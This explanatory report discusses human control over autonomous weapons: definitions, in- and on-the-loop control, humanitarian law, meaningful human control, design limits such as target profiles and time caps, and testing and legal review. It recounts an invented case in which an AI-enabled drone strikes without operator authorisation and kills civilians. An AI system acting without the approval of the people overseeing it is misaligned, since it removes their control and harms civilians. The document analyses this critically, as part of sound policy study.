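# Human control over autonomous weapons through design, operation and operator training

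## What an autonomous weapon is and what human control over it means

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack (in military terms, "engage") targets without a human operator intervening. Armed forces have had such weapons since about 1980, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles, and they need not contain any artificial intelligence. People can control an autonomous weapon by limiting what it can do, by deciding when and how to use it and supervising it while it runs, and by training the people who use it. States have discussed how much control is enough under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and they still disagree.

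### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual example of an autonomous weapon is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to protect ships and that more than twenty other states have adopted. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), it searches for and detects objects, evaluates the threat, tracks the target, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. The crew decides to switch the gun on, but nobody chooses which missile it shoots at.

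A target profile replaces that choice. It is the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as a target, such as a shape, a heat or radar signature, or a speed and direction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. This matters fairly little on a warship at sea, because few harmless objects approach a ship the way a missile does. It matters much more if the profile describes a type of vehicle and the weapon is used on a road. Most current use is against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, but the ICRC sees militaries moving towards more kinds of targets and places.

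A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, although news coverage often confuses the two. The MQ-9 Reaper has no one aboard, but a crew on the ground flies it and fires its weapons. The British government told parliament in 2012 that every use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew, a statement that the campaign group Article 36 reproduced in *Killer Robots* (2013). A weapon can be both far from its operators and autonomous, as a future Reaper might be.

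A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person decides whether to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Project Maven, a US programme, applies image recognition to drone video and satellite images to detect and classify objects for analysts. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. According to Sari, at least one layer of human decision-making lies between the output of such software and any use of force. This distinction is clear in principle but can blur in practice, because automation may leave the operator with little to do except confirm the software's output.

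There is also disagreement about which weapons count as autonomous. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a victim's presence sets them off with no further human act. Sari excludes them because a mine reacts to whatever touches it and does not select among possible targets. He also excludes a homing missile fired at a particular radar, because a person has already selected the target and the missile only refines its aim.

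### One attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage

NATO doctrine treats targeting as a long process of narrowing down. It has a shorter version for targets that turn up during an operation, with seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Suppose a commander wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars in a valley and has the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a small flying bomb that circles an area until its sensor detects something to attack).

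Before the first step, political leaders and senior commanders decide which kinds of targets the force may attack. Staff and lawyers check that enemy radars are lawful targets and list the places that nobody may strike. Engineers and intelligence officers compile the munition's library of hostile radar signals. The commander then decides whether the weapon suits this valley that day, and someone launches it.

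From here the munition works alone. It detects a radar emission (find), locates its source (fix) and tracks it (track). In an ordinary attack, a person would then choose a weapon, check the rules once more and approve the strike (target). With the Harpy, a match between the signal and the library serves as the approval, and the munition dives at the radar (engage). Afterwards, people gather what intelligence they can from the strike (exploit) and judge whether it destroyed the radar, whether it hurt anyone else and whether to launch another munition (assess).

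A Reaper crew attacking the same radar could stop and think at each of the middle steps. With the Harpy, people mostly make their decisions before the launch and after the explosion. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automatic, even in a truly autonomous weapon, because people have chosen the category and the machine only finds members of it. He thinks it is unrealistic for now to expect a deployed weapon to run the whole process, since it would need something close to an intelligence headquarters on board.

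### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe the human's place in the sequence just described, which is called the "loop". A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot fire until that person approves the engagement. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon engages targets by itself while the person watches and can override it. The Phalanx normally works this way. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition of autonomous weapons, which *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces, expressly included such supervised systems. People are *out of the loop* if no one approves or supervises the engagements after activation. *Out of the Loop*, by Schmitt and Thurnher, takes its title from this last phrase and addresses the legal debate that a Human Rights Watch report started in 2012.

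These phrases are useful, but they describe only who can act around the moment of firing, not how good that person's judgement is. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) discusses a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. At the time of the paper, at least thirty countries had supervised defensive systems that did not need a person to press a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre still regard people as in control of these systems, because people set the rules of engagement, decide to activate the system and can turn it off.

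The categories can also overlap. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law at the US Naval War College, opens an article for the Modern War Institute with an invented case. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer, and six noncombatants die. The request suggests an operator in the loop, but the operator had only a short time to refuse, and somebody had built, or at least accepted, a system that could strike without the operator's approval. Trabucco objects that public discussion would focus on the operator and overlook the developers and the planner who had authorised such strikes in remote areas.

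### The legal rules and the people they bind

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, matter most here. *Distinction* requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects, though civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.

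The treaty text places some of these precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, infer that its drafters wanted people to use their judgement in each attack. In practice, too, the law can only work through people who make decisions and can be held to account, because states and armed groups are, as the ICRC points out, abstract entities. Article 36 adds that the rules themselves require moral judgement, since no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. The law also draws its authority from people who could break it but choose to comply, and no one would want a weapon to have that freedom.

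Not everyone accepts that this rules out machine judgement. A 2011 British defence doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes and criticises, held that an aircraft firing on its own sensor data would be "entirely legal" provided that its controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the rule of distinction forbids *combatants* to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. It says critics misunderstand this rule when they claim that autonomous weapons breach it because the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. If that is right, the duty still rests with people, and whether using such a weapon breaches the rule depends on what the person who launched it could expect it to hit in that place.

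A harder disagreement is about when an attack's lawfulness must be judged. For the ICRC, the user must judge at activation that every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. That is feasible only under tight limits on targets, place and time. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, which is still unknown at activation, so nobody can fully meet the duty then. On this view, some of the checking must happen after launch, by a supervisor or by the weapon's own sensors. The law does not settle the disagreement. McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that it prescribes no particular degree of human intervention, but the people involved must be able to intervene enough to meet their existing duties.

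### Meaningful human control and its critics

In April 2013, Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control over individual attacks" as a standard. In its paper, it gave three requirements and said there might be more.

- *Information.* The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there.
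- *Positive action.* A human operator has to do something to initiate the attack.
- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Trabucco objects to all three elements. She argues that the first adds nothing because the law of armed conflict already obliges combatants to gather the relevant information. This seems right for information about the target area and the weapon's effects. It is less clearly right for the reason a *specific* object is a target, because nobody knows that reason when a Harpy is launched. The ICRC and Sari disagree about much the same question, whether existing law already requires this knowledge. Horowitz and Scharre also describe a school of thought that sees meaningful human control only as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey existing rules. On that view, it was never meant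 to add a rule, so some overlap with existing law is not a defect.

Trabucco accepts that requiring positive action, where a person authorises each engagement, amounts to human control, but objects that it gives up the advantages of autonomy, namely speed and freedom from some human mistakes. The strength of this objection depends largely on what "initiating the attack" means. If it means approving every target, the Phalanx fails the test and her objection is strong, but if switching the Phalanx on counts, the objection is much weaker. Article 36's paper leans towards a middle position, in which one attack may include several target objects but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh consideration. Roff and Moyes (who was Article 36's managing partner) admit that the boundaries of a single "attack" remain unsettled. People who borrowed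 the phrase often dropped the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that this makes it unclear whether they want control over attacks, weapons or certain functions of weapons.

Trabucco considers accountability important but separate from control. Accountability applies after an attack and does not change how the system behaves, whereas control must. Roff and Moyes partly answer this by arguing that people who expect to face consequences take more care beforehand. That is plausible for commanders and engineers, but expecting consequences does not help an operator whose weapon has no usable way to intervene.

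United States policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rather than "meaningful human control". Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, reports the US delegation's complaint that the latter phrase obscures the real problems. The American priority is that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Replacing "control" with "judgment" matters in practice because a pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range has exercised judgment, even if there is no way to call the missile back. The word "appropriate" also sets no fixed threshold, so the level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the mission. This makes the standard easy to apply to weapons already in service and hard to fail.

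Article 36 wants a minimum level of human control over every attack, and the American wording sets none. But the terms differ less than the dispute over them might suggest. Horowitz and Scharre quote a later Article 36 briefing that lists "appropriate" and "human judgement" among terms for the same or similar concepts, and Roff and Moyes say that "meaningful" is mainly a placeholder for content that states have yet to agree on. The draft text in Geneva combines the two vocabularies as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it has no binding force. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a CCW review conference in November 2026 failed to launch treaty negotiations.

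### Three levels of control

In *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for the website Just Security, Trabucco proposes dividing control among three groups instead of looking for it in one person at one moment. Developers choose the training data, the software architecture and what the operator's screen shows. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon and limit it to an area, a period and certain categories of target. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop engagements that go wrong. She considers operators essential but thinks they may have the least control of the three, partly because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) and partly because the machine may be too fast for them.

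Human control can also be divided by kind, which groups the same material slightly differently. At the *design level*, people, mostly developers, exercise control before the weapon is used, through its built-in limits, testing and operator interface. The *operation level* covers control during use, including both the commander's decisions before an attack and the operator's supervision during it. The *training level* prepares operators and commanders to understand, use, doubt and stop the system.

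Operator training changes what the person at the console understands and is ready to do, something neither the developer nor the mission order can change directly. Trabucco, however, does not treat training separately. She puts the training of units among the commander's tasks, next to maintenance and software updates, which is a sensible enough description of who is responsible. Roff and Moyes put it in the period before hostilities, together with design and acquisition. Horowitz and Scharre name operator training alongside design and testing in their third condition for meaningful control. They explain that it matters even for weapons that nobody can recall, because a trained operator knows how the weapon will behave in a given environment and where its limits lie. Christopher Ford, a US Army lawyer, also lists operator skill as a precondition of control, separately from an effective interface.

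Training can also fail by itself. A crew may have a well-tested gun, a clear display and a cautious commander, and still not recognise the situation in which the gun is likely to be wrong. Treating training as part of command would make that failure look like the commander's. It would also make it harder to ask whether more training can compensate for a badly designed weapon, or a better weapon for a poorly trained crew.

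## Limits built into the weapon

Designers can limit an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it. They can restrict what it treats as a target, where and for how long it searches, and how many times it attacks. They can also make it shut down or destroy itself, decide in advance what it does if it loses contact with its operators, and prevent it from changing its own settings. The *Rolling text* (2025), a set of draft rules from the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), lists much the same limits. A built-in limit needs nobody's attention during the attack, so it still works when the operator is tired, busy or out of contact. However, it cannot adapt to situations the designers did not foresee.

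### Where built-in limits fit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three kinds.

- *Controls on the weapon* restrict its targets, its area and duration of operation and the size of its effects, and include fail-safe mechanisms.
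- *Controls on the environment* keep civilians and the weapon apart. A force can use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep them out with fences, warnings and exclusion zones.
- *Controls through human-machine interaction* let a person supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

Built-in limits are mostly controls on the weapon, but designers do not set all of them alone. For example, a designer may give a loitering munition an adjustable search area, which a commander then sets for each mission.

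The scheme came partly out of a workshop in Stockholm in 2019. Some experts there thought a sophisticated enough weapon would one day need little control during an attack, while others thought the law requires human judgement however good the weapon becomes. Both groups accepted all three kinds of control as a minimum. The participants also worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and found no single mix of controls that suited every mission. If an enemy can jam the radio link, for instance, supervision may be impossible, and the limits on the weapon matter more. Boulanin and colleagues still doubt that limits on the weapon alone could be enough in most of today's fighting.

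### Narrow and broad target profiles

A target profile restricts which objects can trigger an attack. A mechanism or a computer compares what the weapon's sensor measures with a stored pattern, and triggers the attack if they match. Landmines are the simplest weapons that work this way, though not everyone counts them as autonomous. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), by Richard Moyes, describes an anti-personnel mine with a spring that gives way under more than 10 kg. The mine was designed for enemy soldiers, but the spring responds only to weight, so civilians and animals can also set it off. Every target profile is approximate in this way because it can use only what the sensor measures.

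Some profiles are much closer approximations than others:

| Weapon | What triggers an attack | What else could match |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | An object approaching the ship like a missile | Few other objects at sea |
| Harpy loitering munition | A radar signal in its library | A decoy transmitting the same signal |
| Some torpedoes | The sound of a certain kind of ship | Few other vessels |
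| Anti-vehicle mine | More than about 150 kg of pressure | Any bus, lorry or tractor |
| Anti-personnel mine | More than about 10 kg of pressure | Any adult, most children, many animals |

A weapon with a narrow profile misses more of its real targets. The Harpy, for example, has no signal to match if the enemy crew switches the radar off. A weapon made for one kind of target is also no use against others, so armed forces have good reasons to want broader profiles. Article 36 accepts that a cruder profile may be usable, but only with stricter control over where people use the weapon.

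The ICRC compares a weapon that reacts to the signature of an enemy submarine with one that attacks utility trucks which enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the anti-submarine weapon, but civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily trigger the other. The targets also differ legally, because a military submarine is a lawful target by its nature, whereas a civilian truck is one only while the enemy uses it for military purposes. Better sensors therefore reduce mistaken matches, but even identifying the truck correctly every time would not settle whether anyone may attack it.

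Profiles of people are the hardest to justify for both reasons. No weight, shape or heat signature reliably marks someone as a combatant, and a combatant can become protected at any moment. Armed forces have mostly held back here. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the robotic sentry guns in use in 2020 could detect and track people but passed the decision to fire to a human operator. The US Department of Defense, in a 2012 directive, let forces use supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but did not extend that permission to selecting people as targets. (It replaced the directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).)

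Machine learning lets designers build profiles of things that are hard to describe by weight or radio signal. For example, Hanwha Aerospace trained the software of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile on more than 800,000 image frames so that in an emergency the missile can lock on to fixed targets without an operator. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Stop Saying "AI"* that this is only about nine hours of film at cinema speed, and they question whether it is enough. The answer also depends on how varied the frames are, since a system learns far more from varied pictures than from repetitive ones. Article 36 is more worried that people may be unable to find out which features of an image produce a match. Objects that wrongly match may not look like the target to a human. Commanders cannot guess what will set off a learned profile in the way they can guess that a bus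 will set off an anti-vehicle mine.

A good target profile also doesn't account for the target's surroundings. A Harpy that correctly identifies an enemy radar will dive at it even if the radar is next to a school, unless another limit prevents the attack.

### Boundaries in space and time

A geographic boundary restricts the weapon to searching and attacking within a set area, which can be much smaller than the area it can fly over. Designers can fix the weapon in place or program it to attack only while its measured position is inside the boundary. Users can also mark hospitals, schools and other places inside the boundary that the weapon must not strike. A timer, or an operator who switches the weapon off remotely, can limit how long it stays active.

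These limits depend on equipment that can fail or that an enemy can interfere with. The US Defense Department's list of possible causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch (2023) reproduces, includes coding errors, cyber attacks, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). If someone spoofs the weapon's satellite navigation, its measured position can be inside the boundary while the weapon is several kilometres outside. Operators cannot switch the weapon off remotely if the radio link fails, and a no-strike list does not protect hospitals that are missing from it.

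If the boundary does hold, its benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose that a loitering munition searches for enemy trucks in an area with 2 civilian lookalikes per square kilometre, and that it wrongly matches 1% of the lookalikes it examines. The numbers are invented, but the formula is general:

expected false matches = lookalikes per square kilometre × area searched × false-match rate

If there are two lookalikes per square kilometre and the sensor has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a target, a munition that searches 50 square kilometres will examine 100 lookalikes and make 1 false match on average. If it searches only 5 square kilometres, it will examine 10 lookalikes and make 0.1 false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match falls from about 63% to about 10%, because the sensor examines fewer lookalikes at the same error rate.

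The same formula shows that a weapon with a crude target profile depends more heavily on its other limits. An anti-vehicle mine has a false-match rate of practically 100% for buses that drive over it, so protecting buses depends entirely on keeping them out of the minefield. States therefore required some minefields to be fenced and monitored. But fences decay and guards leave, and most states later decided that such measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

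The calculation also assumes that the lookalikes stay put. Suppose a road brings 20 new lookalikes an hour into the small zone. If the munition is active for four hours, it examines 80 newcomers and the original 10, and the expected number of false matches rises from 0.1 to 0.9, almost as many as in the large area. If it is active for half an hour, the expected number is only 0.2. A boundary in space therefore reduces false matches much less without a time limit, at least where there is traffic.

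Errors may not be independent either. If one bus falsely matches the profile, every bus of that model may match it too. The average number of false matches could still be 1, but most missions would produce none and a few would produce many. A commander who had seen twenty missions without an error might have learned very little about the risk of a twenty-first on a route where those buses run.

### A cap on the number of attacks

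Designers can use software to cap the number of attacks a weapon can make, or give it only one warhead. The cap limits how much damage a faulty target profile can do before a person looks at the situation again, but it does not make any single attack more accurate.

Suppose, for example, that five trucks in the munition's area match its target profile, four of them enemy and one civilian, and that it comes across them in random order. With no cap on attacks, it hits all five. With a cap of two, the chance that it hits the civilian truck is two in five, and with a cap of one it is one in five. A cap of one therefore reduces the expected harm to civilians by 80% compared with no cap. But each attack still has a one in five chance of hitting the civilian truck, and the force now destroys at most one enemy truck instead of four.

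The accuracy of each attack depends on the target profile and the mix of objects in the area. If the commander knows roughly where the four enemy trucks are and draws the 5-square-kilometre zone around them, the munition will find on average 4 real targets and 0.1 false ones, so about one match in forty is wrong. If the trucks have already left, every match is wrong. A munition with one warhead has the strictest possible cap on the number of attacks, but if it hits anything in a zone the trucks have left, it will hit a civilian vehicle.

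A cap on each weapon also does little to limit the total when a force launches many of them, since fifty munitions with one warhead each can make fifty mistakes. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans weapons that scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over an area. It exempts weapons that meet several conditions, including that they carry fewer than ten submunitions and that each submunition can detect and engage a single target. The organisation Article 36 doubts that such numerical limits are the best approach for autonomous weapons, because any figure is likely to be arbitrary. However, an inspector can check even an arbitrary limit more easily than a general duty to keep the number of attacks under control.

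### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

A self-destruct mechanism blows the weapon up when its mission ends or goes wrong. Self-deactivation leaves it inert, for example when its battery runs down. A 1907 treaty already required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC now wants every autonomous weapon that its users cannot monitor and switch off to have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup.

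The history of the M85 shows why a backup is useful. The M85 is a submunition that artillery shells scatter in large numbers, and it has a self-destruct mechanism to reduce the number of unexploded bombs. In Norwegian tests in 2006, slightly more than 1% failed. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) then examined how it had performed in combat. Norwegian People's Aid, the humanitarian organisation that published the study, reports a combat failure rate of probably around 10%.

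Even the lower rate leaves many duds when many bombs are fired. British forces fired about 100,000 M85s at Basra in 2003, and Norwegian People's Aid points out that a 1% failure rate would have left at least 1,000 duds. A 10% rate would have left 10,000. In its *Notice of Re-release* of the study, the organisation adds that complicated self-destruct mechanisms can make duds more unpredictable and more dangerous to clear. The organisation campaigns against cluster munitions, but the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment co-wrote the study, so the finding is hard to dismiss as advocacy.

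The M85 is much cheaper and simpler than a loitering munition, so there is no reason to expect the same 10% from both. But the gap between tests and combat should worry anyone who relies on test-range figures. If the 1% false-match rate in the example above were 10% in battle, the large search area would produce ten false matches instead of one.

A backup helps most if it fails for different reasons from the main mechanism. Two independent mechanisms that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time. If a hard landing breaks both, the second adds almost nothing. A battery that runs out is a good backup because it needs no working trigger.

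### When the radio link fails

Designers have to decide what a weapon does when its operators lose contact with it. It could return to a set place, shut down, destroy itself, finish an attack that has already begun, or look for targets by itself.

Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. The 2012 US directive required designers to ensure that such a weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost its communications link, would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

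Russian jamming in Ukraine has created strong pressure to keep drones useful without a link. Wood and colleagues describe a module from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones for "last mile" autonomy, which takes over the final part of an attack. The company advertises that the module keeps the drone on target when communication is lost or the target moves. This can be compatible with the American rule if the operator chose the target before the link failed, because the drone is then doing roughly what a homing missile does. But if the software can pick a new target after the link has failed, the drone has become an autonomous weapon when nobody can supervise it. The two versions may look identical from the outside and differ only in a few lines of code.

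Whatever the weapon is designed to do when its link fails, an enemy can trigger it by jamming the link. If the weapon destroys itself, a jammer is a cheap and effective defence against it. If it starts searching for targets, the enemy can choose when human supervision ends. The most reasonable compromise seems to be for the weapon to finish an attack only on a target that a person has already chosen, though nobody can then call off the attack if a bus stops next to the target.

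### Weapons that change their own settings

All the limits so far depend on the weapon in the air being the same as the one its designers tested and its commander understood. Designers therefore bar the weapon from modifying itself by freezing its software before launch, so that it cannot widen its target profile, extend its area or continue learning from what its sensors detect.

Article 36 argues that a commander cannot make a sound legal judgement about an attack if the weapon's target profile may change after launch. It does not object to changes between missions if someone approves the new profile and the commander understands it. The ICRC goes further and considers weapons that learn during an attack likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful everywhere. It also holds that states must repeat their legal review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects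 or attacks targets.

A state could try to get around this by approving a weapon that rewrites its own profiles, then arguing that each rewriting is part of the approved design and needs no new review. Article 36 anticipates this argument and replies that it would defeat the purpose of reviews, because what counts as a target is among the most important things to know about a weapon. This reply is convincing because a reviewer who approves the ability to change has not examined any of the profiles that may result.

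Freezing the software may leave a learned profile just as opaque as it was during training. A frozen profile also goes out of date, since the enemy can repaint its vehicles or build better decoys, and this creates pressure for quick updates between missions. The ICRC warns that many weapons acting together in a swarm can behave in ways that none of them would alone. This could happen even if no weapon's software changes.

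### What fixed limits cannot foresee

People set these limits in advance, but some of the facts that decide whether an attack is lawful only arise later. For example, it is unlawful to attack a soldier who surrenders by putting down a rifle and raising both hands, but the ICRC points out that a soldier about to shoulder a weapon may produce similar sensor readings. Even people disagree about some signals. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To program a weapon to recognise surrender, a designer would have to anticipate every gesture that wounded, frightened or exhausted people might make.

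A bus that enters the zone after launch poses a similar problem. The commander may have checked the zone and found no civilians, but the boundary confines only the weapon and doesn't stop the bus from entering.

The ICRC would impose limits tight enough to leave commanders much less to foresee. A commander can't predict everything that might happen in 50 square kilometres over a whole day, but can much more easily predict what might happen in 5 square kilometres of open country over ten minutes, especially if the weapon reacts only to active military radars. Someone may also be able to watch or close the only road to keep buses out.

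Limiting how long the weapon is active works well for radars, missiles and warships, which remain military objects throughout that time. It works less well for trucks, and hardly at all for people. A soldier can surrender or lose consciousness within seconds, so no practical time limit is short enough. The ICRC therefore recommends strict limits on autonomous weapons that attack military objects and a complete ban on those that target people.

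People who expect more from technology might want to add a second profile, of things the weapon must not attack, so that a munition would call off its attack if it detected an ambulance, for example. Article 36 sees several problems with this. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected shapes would make their protection depend on a sensor recognising them. Many vehicles serve as ambulances without clear markings. The second profile might also lead to more attacks, because commanders might feel free to use the weapon in places they know less about.

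These objections are weaker where few kinds of protected object can appear and all of them are easy to recognise. Article 36 gives the example of a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. Article 36 also sensibly suggests that users leave such features out when they estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. An attack would then have to be acceptable even if the munition failed to recognise the ambulance.

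## Testing and legal review before a weapon is fielded

Before an armed force fields an autonomous weapon, engineers test whether its built-in limits work and how often it attacks the wrong target. Lawyers then judge whether the force could use it lawfully. Pilots and gunners can make up for some faults of an ordinary weapon as they use it, but they mostly cannot do so with an autonomous one. The US Department of Defense, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), therefore sees responsibility for safety shifting from users to the people who design, develop and test the system.

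### The stages of testing

*Verification* checks whether engineers have built what the specification describes. If the specification forbids a loitering munition from attacking outside a set area, engineers can inspect the code and feed it thousands of positions on both sides of the boundary. These checks can show that the munition obeys the rule, but not that the rule is a good one. *Validation* checks whether the weapon suits its purpose. A munition that meets a specification to attack tracked vehicles would pass verification but fail validation if the force meant to use it where builders drive tracked excavators.

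In *developmental testing*, the manufacturer and government testers measure how the parts, and then the whole weapon, perform under controlled conditions, while faults are still fairly cheap to fix. They might fly the munition over parked trucks at different heights and in different light to see which changes make it miss a truck or mistake a bus for one. Verification and validation continue throughout this testing.

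In *operational testing*, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions while other people play the enemy. The watchdog group POGO explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (DOT&E is the Pentagon's operational test office) that the aim is to learn whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets technical specifications. Operational tests can also show how well the crew and the weapon work together. The Pentagon's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2024), tells testers to assess whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise when it behaves unexpectedly.

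### Testing a learned target profile

Testers can't read a learned target profile as a list of rules, so they have to judge it by its results on data. The Department of Defense manual separates the data that developers use to train, adjust and measure the software from an independent test set that developers never see. If they could see the test set, they could tune the software until it did well on those images, and the score would no longer predict how well it does on new ones. The independent set must also include conditions unlike those in the training data.

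Separating test images from training images is easy to get wrong because neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical. If someone randomly divided the 800,000 frames used to develop South Korea's Cheongeom missile, many test images would be near copies of training images.

Even an honest score can mislead if the test contains a different mix of objects from the battlefield. Suppose testers show the munition's software 500 enemy trucks and 500 civilian ones, and it matches 450 of the enemy trucks and 5 of the civilian ones. The force then uses it over a busy road with 5 enemy trucks and 500 civilian ones, where the software is exactly as good as before:

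| Measure | In the test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of enemy trucks that it matches) | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy (share of all trucks that it classifies correctly) | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Precision (share of its matches that are enemy trucks) | 98.9% | 47% |

On the road, more than half of the matches are civilian trucks. Accuracy still goes up, because nearly all the trucks are civilian and the software correctly ignores 99% of those. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns more generally that technical measures of a system may not directly reflect how it performs in operations.

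### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of trials and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. After such a run, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that they cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

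Thirty trials without a failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about 10%, and 300 cannot rule out about 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

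The meaning of a test result also depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial is one civilian lookalike, 3,000 trials without a false match show a false-match rate below 1 in 1,000 lookalikes. A munition that examines 100 lookalikes on every mission could still make a false match on nearly one mission in ten. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 missions would take about 3,000 missions without a false match.

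Few armed forces would fire 3,000 missiles to test one design. Testers can fly the sensor without a warhead and run many more trials on a computer. Simulated trials only count towards the 3,000 if the simulation resembles reality in the ways that affect the result. For example, if the simulated bus lacks the hot engine that fools the real sensor, even a million runs will miss the fault.

### Enemies, new terrain and software updates

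The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which troops will use the weapon. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, traffic and enemy actions could easily combine into billions or trillions of different situations. Testers cannot sample these at random, because the war has not happened yet. If they could, the number of situations would not be a problem in itself, just as a pollster can learn about a large country by asking a few thousand randomly chosen people.

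An adaptive enemy makes the problem worse. Suppose the munition ignores any truck under a striped tarpaulin, and each test truck has a 1 in 2,000 chance of having one. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 trials include no such truck. In that case, if the munition makes no other mistakes, the testers will correctly conclude that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 trucks. But once the enemy notices the weakness and covers all its trucks this way, the munition will miss every one. Testers can look for such weaknesses by playing the enemy, as the Pentagon recommends, but they cannot show that they have found them all.

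Troops also use weapons in ways that nobody planned. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for static targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could adjust their technique, but an autonomous vehicle designed for well-marked American roads has no driver to adapt to unmarked roads or to British traffic on the left. Testers would have to find out whether the vehicle itself can handle these conditions.

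A software update changes the weapon, so results from earlier trials may no longer apply. If engineers can show that the update affects only the battery display, most of the results still hold. But retraining a target profile can change the weapon's response to any image, and even training twice on the same data can produce different software. Running 3,000 new trials at 100 a day takes a month, while a force that faces new decoys may want an update every week. The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires tests to confirm that AI-enabled weapons can be reprogrammed quickly, and further tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work.

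The Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends adding formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software. Engineers could probably prove that a munition never attacks while its measured position is outside the boundary. It is much harder even to define "bus" precisely enough to prove that the munition never identifies one as a target.

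### What legal reviewers ask

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, lawyers carry out a preliminary review before formal development and complete a review before fielding.

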